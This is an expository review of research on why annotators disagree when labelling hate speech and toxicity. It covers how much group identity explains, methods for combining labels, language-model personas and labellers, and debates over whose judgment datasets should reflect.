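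People can seem to disagree more than they do because their own ratings are inconsistent. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant a face looked had an average correlation of 0.37 with other people's ratings, but the same people's first and second ratings correlated at only 0.62. Correcting for this inconsistency raises the correlation between people to about 0.6. Most hate-speech datasets have only one label per annotator for each text, so researchers cannot make this correction and may mistake carelessness for a difference of opinion.

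### As much disagreement within groups as overall

White participants rated the tweets as less racist, on average, than Black and Latino participants did. But Martinez found much more disagreement than agreement within each racial category. According to Dolan, participants in each category disagreed with one another as much as participants in the whole sample did.

If members of one group are stricter in general, the gap between group averages appears in the person component. The component for people's readings of each tweet captures any tendency of one group to object more to particular tweets. So if people disagreed mainly along racial lines, both components would shrink a lot when the analysis covered only Black, only Latino or only white participants.

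Latino participants disagreed among themselves about as much as participants overall did, even though many of the tweets concerned the border wall and they might be expected to share a reaction to attacks on people like themselves. However, "Latino" covers people with very different family histories and views on immigration, and some may not have seen themselves as the targets.

People of all races tended to agree that tweets with more aggressive language were more racist. Their disagreements were partly related to political ideology, support for social hierarchies and symbolic racism, which includes the belief that lack of effort rather than discrimination explains racial inequality. Sap and colleagues' scale of racist beliefs measures similar beliefs and also predicted ratings better than race did.

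A significant part of the disagreement came from people ranking the tweets differently. Two participants might both average 5, even though one gave a tweet about the wall an 8 and a tweet about the travel ban a 2, and the other did the reverse. They would seem to agree if we compared only their averages.

Martinez concludes that comparing averages creates an illusion of cohesive races with distinct views. Martinez told Dolan that psychologists' usual methods were "sophisticated ways of creating caricatures of the people we studied". This is a good criticism of anyone who treats a Black annotator's rating as "the Black view", but it does not make the average gap an illusion. If two equal groups differed by a d of 0.30, the variation within each group would be only about 2% smaller than in the whole sample, which would be hard to notice. Martinez's finding is what we would expect if the average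 gaps were real but modest.

### What can change the shares

According to *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, the person component may show that some people hold generally higher or lower opinions than others, or only that they use the scale differently. Two annotators may find a tweet equally racist, but one gives it a 9 while the other avoids the highest rating out of caution. The researchers therefore count only the interaction between person and item as clear evidence of personal taste. In the example of Ana and Ben, this would halve the amount of disagreement counted as taste.

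Disagreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge and how they answer. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that people agreed more about simple, visible qualities such as masculinity than about qualities they had to infer, such as trustworthiness. They also agreed more when they answered yes or no. Racism often has to be inferred, and Martinez used a nine-point scale, so both results suggest that disagreement in that study would be high. Asking annotators for a yes or no could produce more agreement about the same tweets.

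The choice of texts can also affect the shares. Adding 50 harmless tweets about the weather to Martinez's set would make the tweet component much larger, because nearly everyone would rate them 1, but annotators would still disagree just as much about immigration. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used a similar mix of texts.

The tweets in Martinez's study were all about immigration, which some participants may not have considered a racial topic. If some thought hostility to immigrants could not be racist by definition, part of the disagreement was about what "racist" means. Posts that explicitly attack Black people might produce more agreement, both within and between groups.

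### Predicting the next label

If identity explains so little, a program given an annotator's identity should predict their labels hardly better than one without it. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using part of Deepak Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to call African American English toxic, for example, many of them may not be.

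The researchers used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people, about 22 each. Their basic model used one shared language model to process the comments and a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned that person's rating habits. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as all women or everyone aged 18 to 24. A third version had the same layers but shuffled the annotators between groups at random. If the third version did as well as the second, any improvement over the basic model would have come from the extra layers rather than from information about identity.

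The table gives macro F1 scores for comments whose ratings the models had not been given. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "toxic" and "not toxic", so a model cannot score well by labeling every comment toxic. Groups rated different comments, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.680 | 0.677 | 0.676 |
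| Women | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.624 |
| Non-binary people | 0.563 | 0.568 | 0.580 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0.594 | 0.604 | 0.605 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Real groups were no more useful than random ones, and the same was true when the researchers grouped people by education or sexual orientation.

Gender and age may still be connected with ratings, because all three versions could learn from about 17 earlier ratings by each person. If older annotators tend to be stricter, the model can learn that a particular older annotator is strict from their past ratings, without being given their age. The experiment shows that demographic information adds little to a record of someone's past ratings. It did not test race, and the comments covered many kinds of toxicity. Orlikowski and colleagues expect that annotators' groups would matter more if the texts were about those groups.

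### Identity as a name tag

A second experiment did include race. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. One covered the offensiveness of Reddit comments and another the safety of conversations with chatbots. The other three concerned sentiment, politeness and intimacy. The researchers trained Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to predict each person's rating of a text. They gave it one of four kinds of information:

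- The text alone.
- The text and the annotator's race, age, gender and education.
- The text and a number identifying the annotator.
- The text, the number and the demographic details.

When the model already had other ratings by the same annotators, demographic details improved its predictions a little, and each annotator's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographic details to the number made no substantial difference, as in the 2023 experiment.

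The researchers then tested the model on people whose ratings it had never seen. An annotator's ID number is useless for predicting a new person's ratings, but demographic details should help if the model has learned how, say, young Black women tend to rate comments. Adding those details gave almost no improvement over using the text alone.

To find out why the details had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of race, age, gender and education was unique in the test data with people whose combination was common. The details helped a lot for people with unique combinations but did not consistently help for the others. If only one annotator is a Hispanic man in his early seventies with a doctorate, his description identifies him. The model learns how he rates texts, which is not reliable evidence of how other Hispanic men of his age rate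 them.

Information about who the annotators were also helped the model predict how divided they would be about a text. For texts that caused a lot of disagreement, the predicted spread of ratings was closest to the actual spread when the model had the annotators' identifying numbers. The extra information made much less difference for texts on which people mostly agreed.

Demographic details may have failed to improve predictions for new annotators because the groups differ very little, or because the model had too few people to learn from. The offensiveness data came from 262 annotators. If 26 of them belonged to a minority group whose ratings averaged 0.30 standard deviations higher, the gap would be about one and a half times its standard error, so a model could easily miss it. However, the sentiment data came from 1,481 people, and demographic details did not help with new annotators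 there either.

The same limit applies to language models stronger than Llama 3. If race explains 2% of the variation in ratings, a model that predicted every racial group's average rating exactly could not use race to explain more than 2%. Explaining more would require groups or topics with larger differences. The limit also applies to projects that prompt a language model to answer as "a 40-year-old Black woman" instead of hiring annotators, because women who fit that description disagree with each other.

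However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' identifying numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. The results may differ because of the dataset or the design of the model. One plausible reason is that an identifying number only helps if the model has seen enough ratings from that person, whereas a demographic group pools the ratings of many people. A project with two or three labels from each annotator might therefore benefit more from demographic information than one with 50.

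### The same annotator and a different word

Past ratings predict best partly because they can reveal what a person objects to, as well as how strict they are in general. In *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) studied this interaction between annotator and text, using a dataset in which 48 people judged whether a word had a hateful meaning in a particular sentence. Three people judged each of about 4,000 examples, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45.

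Two women judged whether "shrink", meaning a psychiatrist, was hateful in a sentence where the speaker reported what "my shrink" had said about someone. Both women called things hateful more often than most annotators did, but only one found "shrink" hateful. The other had labelled "napoleon" hateful in a sentence about eating a pastry of that name, which may have been a slip. Neither her gender nor her general strictness would have predicted both of her answers.

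The researchers tested which characteristics were related to whether an annotator disagreed with the majority label. They used Cramér's V, which measures the association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the outcome here is yes-or-no, squaring V gives the share of the variation explained.

| Characteristic | Cramér's V | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's gender | 0.020 (not significant) | 0.04% |
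| Annotator's age group | 0.035 | 0.1% |
| How often the annotator says "hateful" | 0.056 | 0.3% |
| Annotator's ethnicity | 0.071 | 0.5% |
| What the word says about a person | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Which annotator it was | 0.141 | 2.0% |
| Annotator combined with what the word says | 0.29 | 8.4% |

"What the word says about a person" means the aspect of them it describes, such as their appearance, profession or ethnicity. Knowing who the annotator was explained four times as much of the disagreement as knowing their ethnicity, and the combination of annotator and type of word explained four times as much again.

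The last figure is inflated, though. With 48 annotators and at least ten types of word, there are some 480 combinations, with about 25 labels each. In groups that small, chance alone would produce a Cramér's V of about 0.20. Subtracting the variation expected from chance reduces the 8.4% to about 4.4%, and the 2.0% for annotators to about 1.6%. Annotator and type of word together still explain more than the two do separately, but the advantage is much smaller than in the table.

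The outcome also differs from a rating because it records only whether an annotator disagrees with the majority. That annotator may be stricter or more lenient than the others, so two groups could disagree equally often while making opposite judgments. If most annotators came from one ethnic group, members of other groups would also disagree with the majority more often. The 0.5% for ethnicity is therefore not directly comparable with the 2% for race in Sap and colleagues' study.

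Annotators who rarely chose "hateful" disagreed with the majority relatively often about words for appearance or social class, while for words about family and social relationships, annotators who often chose "hateful" disagreed more. Hoeken and colleagues also trained models to predict the labels. Adding information about annotators brought the predictions closer to the human pattern of disagreement, but the models still underestimated how much people disagreed.

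### Why a small share can still matter

Combining labels from many annotators tends to cancel out individual leniency and strictness, but it cannot cancel out a difference between groups if nearly all the annotators come from the same group.

Suppose one group's ratings are lower than another's by a d of 0.30, and a project recruits only from the lower-rating group. Its average ratings will be 0.15 standard deviations lower than those of a pool with equal numbers from both groups. With five annotators per text, this hardly matters, because chance differences between individuals will typically move the average by about 0.45 standard deviations. With 45 annotators, the two errors are about the same size, and with 100, the error from recruiting only one group is larger. A classifier trained on thousands of texts can average out many individual quirks even if each text has only a few labels,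 but it will still learn the tendency its annotators share.

Majority votes can also enlarge a small difference. If half of the lower-rating group would call a borderline post racist, a d of 0.30 means that about 62% of the other group would. Group membership would explain only 1.4% of the variation in annotators' yes-or-no answers. But a panel of five from the lower-rating group, deciding by majority vote, would label the post racist 50% of the time, compared with 71% for a panel of five from the other group.

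Identity can explain a small share of the disagreement overall but more of it on particular topics, as Larimore and colleagues found when they sorted tweets by subject. The target of a text also matters, though it does not always explain much. In *A Tale of Two Tweets*, Black participants were about one point harsher than white participants, but only on anti-Black tweets. The interaction between the participant's race and the target's race explained about 3% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors, with a plausible range of 1% to 6%. A seemingly large gap between group averages can therefore be a poor guide to how individuals rate a text, even when it is about their own group.

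Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) suggest that combinations of identities might matter more than single ones, since being a man can mean something different depending on education. Testing gender and education separately would miss an effect that appeared only among men without a degree, for example. Maurer and colleagues found such a pattern in the Berkeley corpus, where ideology was related to ratings only in combination with age.

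The 2025 experiment gave the model four characteristics at once and still found almost no benefit for new annotators. This weakens the case for combined identities but does not settle it, because each combination contained few people. The experiment's chatbot-safety data came from one of the DICES datasets, in which 104 people rated nearly all of the same 350 conversations. With this design, researchers can measure each person's strictness precisely and compare groups on identical material. But if the 104 people were divided evenly into ten combinations of race and gender, each would have about ten members, and the difference between two combinations would need a d of nearly 0.9 to reach statistical significance. Having the same people rate more conversations would not help, because the uncertainty comes from having so few people in each combination.

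## Combining the labels of annotators who disagree

A classifier usually needs one label per text, so a project whose annotators disagree has to combine their answers. Most projects take a majority vote, and the result can depend heavily on which annotators rated the text.

Suppose an in-group annotator, meaning someone who belongs to the group a post is about, has a 0.8 probability of flagging the post as hateful, and any other annotator has a 0.3 probability. Suppose also that the annotators vote independently. These probabilities are illustrative, and the gap between them is larger than most that researchers have measured. The table shows the results for a panel of five.

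| In-group annotators on the panel | Average share who flag the post | Chance that the majority labels it hateful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% |
| 3 | 60% | 72% |
| 4 | 70% | 87% |
| 5 | 80% | 94% |

If one of the five annotators is in-group, the post has a 30% chance of getting at least three votes. This happens if that annotator and at least two of the other four flag it (0.8 × 0.348), or if that annotator does not and at least three of the others do (0.2 × 0.084).

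Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the in-group's view less likely to prevail. If one annotator in ten belongs to the in-group, a random panel of five labels the post hateful 24% of the time, while a random panel of 25 does so only about 6% of the time.

Majority votes can also produce inconsistent labels, as Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Two posts may contain the same phrase but go to different panels of annotators, only one of which finds it offensive. A classifier trained on both posts then learns from contradictory examples.

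*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority voting a "primary site of demographic discrimination" and argues that it typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. A majority can override a minority, but the minority does not always want more posts flagged. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), Giorgi, Cima and colleagues compared in-group annotators with everyone else in the Berkeley corpus and found significant differences for 16 of 29 groups. Ten of these groups flagged more of the posts about themselves than others did, and six flagged fewer. For those six, a majority vote would tend to flag more posts about the group than its own members would.

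### Giving some votes more weight

The simplest correction is to keep the panel and count some votes more than once. This requires knowing each annotator's label and group, and which group the post is about. If the vote of the one in-group annotator in the example counts three times, the panel labels the post hateful when that person and at least one other flag it, or when all four others do. This raises the chance of a hateful label from 30% to 61%.

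The drawback is that one person now largely decides the label. An in-group annotator would have three votes even if they were careless or had unusual views.

Survey researchers also use weights to make a sample match a population. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply this method to annotation. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators. If a group makes up half the population but a third of the annotators, its weight is 1.5 and everyone else's is 0.75. Dividing both weights by 0.75 gives 2 and 1, so they add one copy of each of the group's labels and train the model on the enlarged dataset.

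They tested this in a simulation based on real labels for 3,000 tweets. Half of the simulated population was 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other half was less likely by the same amount. Models trained on an unbalanced pool were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive. Copying labels removed nearly all of this extra error. F1 scores hardly changed, because a model that predicts 60% instead of 70% still classifies the tweet as offensive. For hate speech, which was rarer, the method made no clear difference except on tweets that divided the annotators.

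The gains would probably be smaller in practice, because the two groups in the simulation were designed to differ. Weighting real annotators by race would do little about disagreements that follow racial attitudes rather than race itself. Matching a population also gives a group that makes up 5% of it only 5% of the weight, even for posts that attack that group.

### Training on the full spread of labels

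A project can also skip the vote and train a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. If two of five annotators flag a post, the model learns from "40% hateful" instead of "not hateful". The Polish classifier in *Bielik Guard* learns from such percentages. In the example, replacing one annotator with an in-group member raises the expected share from 30% to 40%, which reflects the change in the panel without exaggerating it.

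Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which training a model to also predict the spread of annotators' labels improved its performance, even at identifying parts of speech, where people disagree much less.

However, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that the spread does not show who disagreed. If two members of a five-person panel flag a post, it gets 40% whether they are the panel's only in-group members or two careless annotators. Someone also still has to decide what percentage is high enough to remove a post.

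### Predicting each annotator separately

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues postponed the majority vote until after training to keep track of who disagreed. Their model needs a record of which annotator gave each label. It predicts each annotator's label with a separate final layer, like the basic model in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The predictions can then be combined by majority vote, and their spread indicates how divided the annotators would be.

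The researchers tested this on the Gab posts that 18 psychology students had labelled for hate speech. The model predicted the majority label slightly better than one trained directly on majority labels, with an F1 score of 0.595 against 0.573. It raised fewer false alarms but caught 60% of the posts that the majority had called hateful, compared with 69% for the other model. The spread of its predictions also matched the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A platform could use that spread to send divisive posts to human reviewers.

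This method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, where some annotators had given fewer than 100 labels, the method beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes clustering annotators who tend to agree and pooling the labels within each cluster, which should reduce this problem.

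Predicting each annotator's labels separately does not preserve a minority's view if a majority vote then combines the predictions. For example, two in-group annotators among 18 would still be outvoted.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the person running the classifier decide whose predicted ratings count. The user specifies a jury, for example 12 people of whom six are women and three are Black. The system randomly picks annotators from the dataset who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries and returns the median result. It also shows how often the juries reached different verdicts, and the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the decision.

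The researchers used Deepak Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset, which rates comments from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities reduced it to 0.61, which fits the finding that past ratings predict better than demographics. The standard classifier's error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for white annotators (0.87). The jury model nearly closed this gap (0.65 and 0.60).

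The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators. Their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be more divisive than the rest. But some of these differences may have come from the new jury model rather than the make-up of the juries. Running that model with the original mix of annotators would separate the two causes.

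The 14% figure also does not show that the new verdicts were better. That depends on whose judgment should count, which jury learning leaves the user to decide. In the example, on average, 47% of a 12-person jury would flag the post if four members belonged to the in-group, and 55% would if six did. Someone who wanted a particular verdict could choose a mix of jurors to get it. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries.

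### Predicting the target group's view

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) replaced the user's choice with a rule to consult the group that the text might harm. One model identifies the group a comment targets. A second predicts how annotators from that group would rate the comment, using their demographic details and their answers to a survey about their online experiences and opinions. The output is the group's predicted average rating and an estimate of how much its members would disagree.

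The researchers also used Kumar and colleagues' data. Their predictions of the target group's average rating were wrong by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. But if the first model misidentifies the target group, the system predicts the wrong people's ratings. Among 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the first model identified exactly the right groups for only 58 and was at least partly right for 81. Its most common omission was a racial group.

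The improvement may also come partly from the model recognising individual annotators. More than 91% of the combinations of demographic details and survey answers belonged to just one annotator. The researchers split the data by comment, so many annotators in the test set had probably also rated comments used in training. A detailed description could then identify the annotator, as it did in Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 experiment. Adding race alone did not reduce the error for individual ratings, which was 0.88 with or without it.

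Fleisig and colleagues warn against using their model in place of annotators from minority groups. They suggest using it to find texts that members of a particular group should look at.

### Demographic models in 2026

These systems used older language models. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report better results with a newer method. They turn each annotator's demographic details into a list of numbers. Training moves two annotators' lists closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. The model combines an annotator's list with a numerical representation of the text to predict the label that annotator would give.

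The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual labels in the Berkeley corpus and Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. It shows two of the several language models the researchers tried for representing the text. The last row is calculated from the share of test labels that were hateful or toxic.

| Method | Hate speech, Sentence-BERT | Hate speech, RoBERTa | Toxicity, Sentence-BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
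|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.702 | 0.486 | 0.613 |
| Separate layer for each annotator | 0.608 | not reported | 0.543 | not reported |
| New demographic method | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Answering "yes" to everything | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The new method scores much higher than training on majority labels when both use Sentence-BERT, but with RoBERTa its lead shrinks to 0.008 for hate speech, well within the variation between training runs, and to 0.032 for toxicity. The large gap with Sentence-BERT is therefore mostly due to an unusually poor result for the majority-trained model, which scored lower than a program that called every comment hateful. The best toxicity score is only slightly above what a program would get by calling every comment toxic.

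The separate layers did badly partly because most annotators had labelled only about 20 texts. Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that rich combinations of characteristics contribute substantially to predictions, contrary to what Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023.

Their experiment cannot establish this because it does not rule out the name-tag effect. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate-speech data, 2,315 appeared in the training data and 2,263 in the test data, so the model had already learned from nearly everyone it was tested on. Testing it on new annotators, or shuffling the demographic details between people, would show how much it had learned about groups.

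The study also provides little evidence on whether the method represents minorities better. Non-binary annotators supplied only 64 of the 10,359 test labels for hate speech, and Zhang and Çöltekin caution against relying on results from such small groups.

### Language models with a persona

A project can also replace annotators' ratings by asking a language model to answer as, say, a 55-year-old conservative man. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) began by measuring how strongly such characteristics are related to people's ratings. In ten datasets, demographic details and, where available, attitudes and habits explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings. In a survey of American voters, similar information explained 72% of the variation in how people voted for president in 2012.

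They then had six large models predict individual ratings with and without a persona. On Sap and colleagues' posts, the persona slightly increased GPT-4's average error, from 0.70 to 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reduced the error of Llama 2, a much weaker model, from 1.70 to 0.91, which was still worse than GPT-4 without a persona. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and likewise found that demographic prompts can improve predictions but need careful checking.

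Giorgi and colleagues found that model personas largely failed to reproduce the differences between groups of human annotators. For each of about 136,000 labels in the Berkeley corpus, they gave a model called Solar the annotator's demographic details and asked it to label the same post. They then compared each group of annotators with everyone else, separately for each target group. Human annotators differed significantly in 46% of 1,950 comparisons, and the personas in only 3.3%. In the 36 cases where both differed, the size and direction of the human differences were unrelated to those of the personas (r = −0.105).

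Solar is a small model from 2023. The far more capable models available in late 2026 may reproduce group averages much better, but they would also need to reproduce the disagreement within groups. Five simulated in-group annotators who always give the same answer provide no more information than one. In the example, such a panel would label the post hateful 80% of the time, like a single in-group annotator, whereas five real in-group annotators would do so 94% of the time.

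### Human and model labels for TikTok comments

Language models can also label texts without a persona. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with human ones in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, using comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Six crowd workers and GPT-5.2 judged whether comments were hostile to immigrants by answering two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. People had agreed poorly in a pilot with a single broad question (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175).

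The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels and tested them on 1,020 comments labeled by majority vote of the crowd workers. The table shows the models' macro F1 scores.

| Training labels | Cost | German BERT | ModernGBERT | GBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
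| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2 was about as good a source as the crowd workers. Its main advantage was that it could label many more comments for less money. Its larger set of labels cost about a tenth as much as the human labels, and three of the four classifiers did better with it.

These scores measure how well the classifiers reproduced the majority view of six annotators, who all lived in Germany and were mostly white. If immigrants would have judged some comments differently, a classifier that matched their judgments would have scored lower. The researchers also scored the classifiers against estimates that accounted for the annotators' disagreement, with similar results. This makes the test less dependent on majority voting, but it cannot add the views of people who were not on the panel. An expert who relabelled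 120 of the comments agreed with the majority on 88% of them.

GPT-5.2 matched the human labels less well on some topics. It labelled comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, although there were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much.

The classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence was over 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these mistakes.

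## Who should label potentially harmful text

Every method of combining labels reproduces somebody's judgment, and so does a language model that imitates human labels, so whoever collects the labels has to decide whose judgment to use. Experiments can show how different people would label a post, but the choice among those people also depends on what the labels are for and what would be fair to everyone affected.

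Researchers and platforms have given four main answers:

- The people whom the text targets should label it.
- A representative sample of the public, or of a platform's users, should label it.
- Trained annotators should apply a written rule.
- Projects should keep the disagreement, and whoever uses the labels should openly choose whose to count.

### The people the text targets

There are two arguments for having the people targeted by hate speech do the labelling. The first is that they recognise attacks that others miss, so their labels are more accurate. The second is that they suffer when a platform leaves an attack up, so they deserve a say in what counts as one. The second argument doesn't depend on their being more accurate than other people. Similarly, a town might consult the people who live beside an airport about night flights, even if an engineer could measure the noise better.

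The philosophical background to the knowledge argument is *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988), an essay about objectivity in science. Haraway argues that everyone sees the world from a particular position, and calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere a "god trick". Presenting majority votes in a dataset as the truth, without reporting who voted, is a similar pretence. Haraway thinks there is good reason to trust the views of people with little power, because they are familiar with how others forget or deny things.

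But Haraway also argues that seeing from below takes skill, which belonging to a group does not guarantee, and that the resulting claims need as much critical examination as any others. "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science," Haraway writes. On this view, a Black annotator's reading of a post about Black people deserves particular attention but may still be wrong.

Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025), in *TIDEs*, describe a dataset labelled entirely by members of the targeted group. The first author and four paid annotators, all trans or nonbinary, sorted 3,479 posts from Tumblr, Truth Social, YouTube and Reddit into transphobic and not transphobic. The researchers hired people familiar with online transphobia, gave them a codebook of examples and invited them to add to it. Such familiarity helps annotators recognise coded language. For example, some hostile writers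 call a trans woman a "TIM", short for "trans-identified male", which an outsider might take for a name.

Two people labelled each post, and they initially disagreed on 543 posts, or 16%. If each labelled 45% of posts transphobic, the share in the finished dataset, they would have disagreed on about half by chance alone. On that assumption, their chance-corrected agreement was roughly 0.68, which is high for this kind of task. However, the first author was one of the two labellers for every post, so one person's views may have influenced the whole dataset.

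The annotators settled their disagreements in meetings. In one post, the writer could not understand why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator thought the writer was misgendering a trans woman, while another thought the writer was defending a trans man. They labelled the post transphobic because, on either reading, the writer was judging someone's gender by their appearance.

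A classifier trained on these labels scored an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the better of two Perspective API scores. This does not show that trans annotators are more accurate than others, because their own labels were used as the correct answers. Testing the knowledge argument would require labels from outsiders for the same posts and an independent check, such as whether each annotator could explain the coded terms.

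The harm argument doesn't depend on such a test, but it applies to people whose posts a platform wrongly removes as well as to the targets of attacks it misses. With posts in African American English (AAE), these groups overlap, since Black users may belong to both. With other texts, the two groups may have little in common.

The main objection to both arguments is that people should not judge matters in which they have a stake. In the Berkeley corpus, Black annotators reacted more strongly to comments about Black people, and white annotators to comments about white people. But outsiders are not neutral either. Annotators who denied racial inequality, for example, rated anti-Black posts as less racist. This is a good reason not to exclude in-group annotators, but it does not justify excluding everyone else. The harm argument also does not show that the people harmed should spend hours reading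 abuse, since they could influence the labels by helping to write the rules instead.

### A sample of the public

A platform's rules bind all its users, so there is a democratic case for giving them all an equal say. Someone must first decide whether to sample the platform's users, a country's population or the people likely to see a particular post, and these groups may disagree. The annotators usually recruited represent none of these groups. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young.

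The sample also has to be large. Röttger and colleagues say that dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, are needed per text to represent a population's beliefs. If the public is evenly divided about a post, a random panel of five gives a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, and a panel of 100 gives one of about 10. Labelling 5,000 posts with panels of 100 would take 500,000 ratings. Even then, a group that makes up 13% of the population would have about 13 members on each panel, so the margin of error for that group's view would be about 27 points.

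Equal votes also let a majority decide how much abuse a minority must tolerate. Suppose everyone in that 13% objects to an insult aimed at them, as do 40% of other people. Only 48% of the public objects, so the insult stays up. Defenders of a public sample can reply that democracies protect minorities with rights a majority cannot vote away. A platform could likewise ban threats and slurs regardless of what its users think, but it would then need a written rule as well as a sample.

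Supporters might also hope that users would more readily accept decisions made by other users. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* tested this idea in a 2022 experiment. US Facebook users saw moderation decisions randomly attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but whether they agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. People might feel differently about a jury they had served on, and a fair process can be unpopular. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a public sample would settle many disputes.

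### Trained annotators with a written rule

Written rules should help a platform treat similar posts alike, whoever labels them, and they let users find out beforehand what the platform forbids. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines made annotators far more consistent. The labels then depend less on the annotator's own perspective and more on that of whoever wrote the rules.

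In January 2025, Meta began to allow users to call trans people mentally ill for being trans, as Lameiro and colleagues describe. An annotator who applied Meta's rules correctly would have had to label such a post differently after the change, although it would have been no less hurtful.

Companies usually write their own rules for labeling potentially harmful text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI researchers say they tried to make their categories reflect "generalizable viewpoints". They also acknowledge that majority votes can underrepresent minority views.

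Röttger and colleagues defend written rules because such rules show which belief was chosen, so that people can challenge it. They add that whoever writes a rule may disregard minority beliefs unless marginalised people help write it. People also need to be able to read the rules to challenge them, and in 2021 it was a whistleblower who shared 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators had been using.

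Even experienced moderators disagree about how to apply rules. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities over five years. Moderators disputed roughly one case in seven, often because a user's intent was unclear, as with trolling. The cases covered many kinds of misconduct, so the proportion for hate speech alone could differ.

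The wording of the question can also change how people apply a rule. Fleisig and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people were less likely to say that a rule had been broken than to say that the features it prohibited were present. Similarly, "Does this post compare a group to animals?" might get more yes answers than "Does this post break the rule against comparing groups to animals?"

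Rules cannot help annotators who do not understand the text. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), an industry practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Companies often fail to match texts with moderators who understand them because language-identification software works poorly for such languages.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each text. These records could make gaps in the guidelines easier to find. If most disputes involved the same guideline, its writers and critics would know where to focus their revisions and objections.

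### Keeping the disagreement

*The Consensus Trap* reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that projects should stop searching for one right answer. It treats disagreement as information about how differently people experience a text, which is lost when a project keeps only a single label.

Fleisig and colleagues add that researchers often confuse two meanings of "bias": statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But if that annotator knows more than the others about the community a post is about, the average label may be the prejudiced one.

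Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, which counts every opinion equally and suits a community setting its own norms, to "expert-driven" labelling, which suits medical texts. Lived experience can count as expertise. They want each project to choose a point on this spectrum openly instead of taking a majority vote by default.

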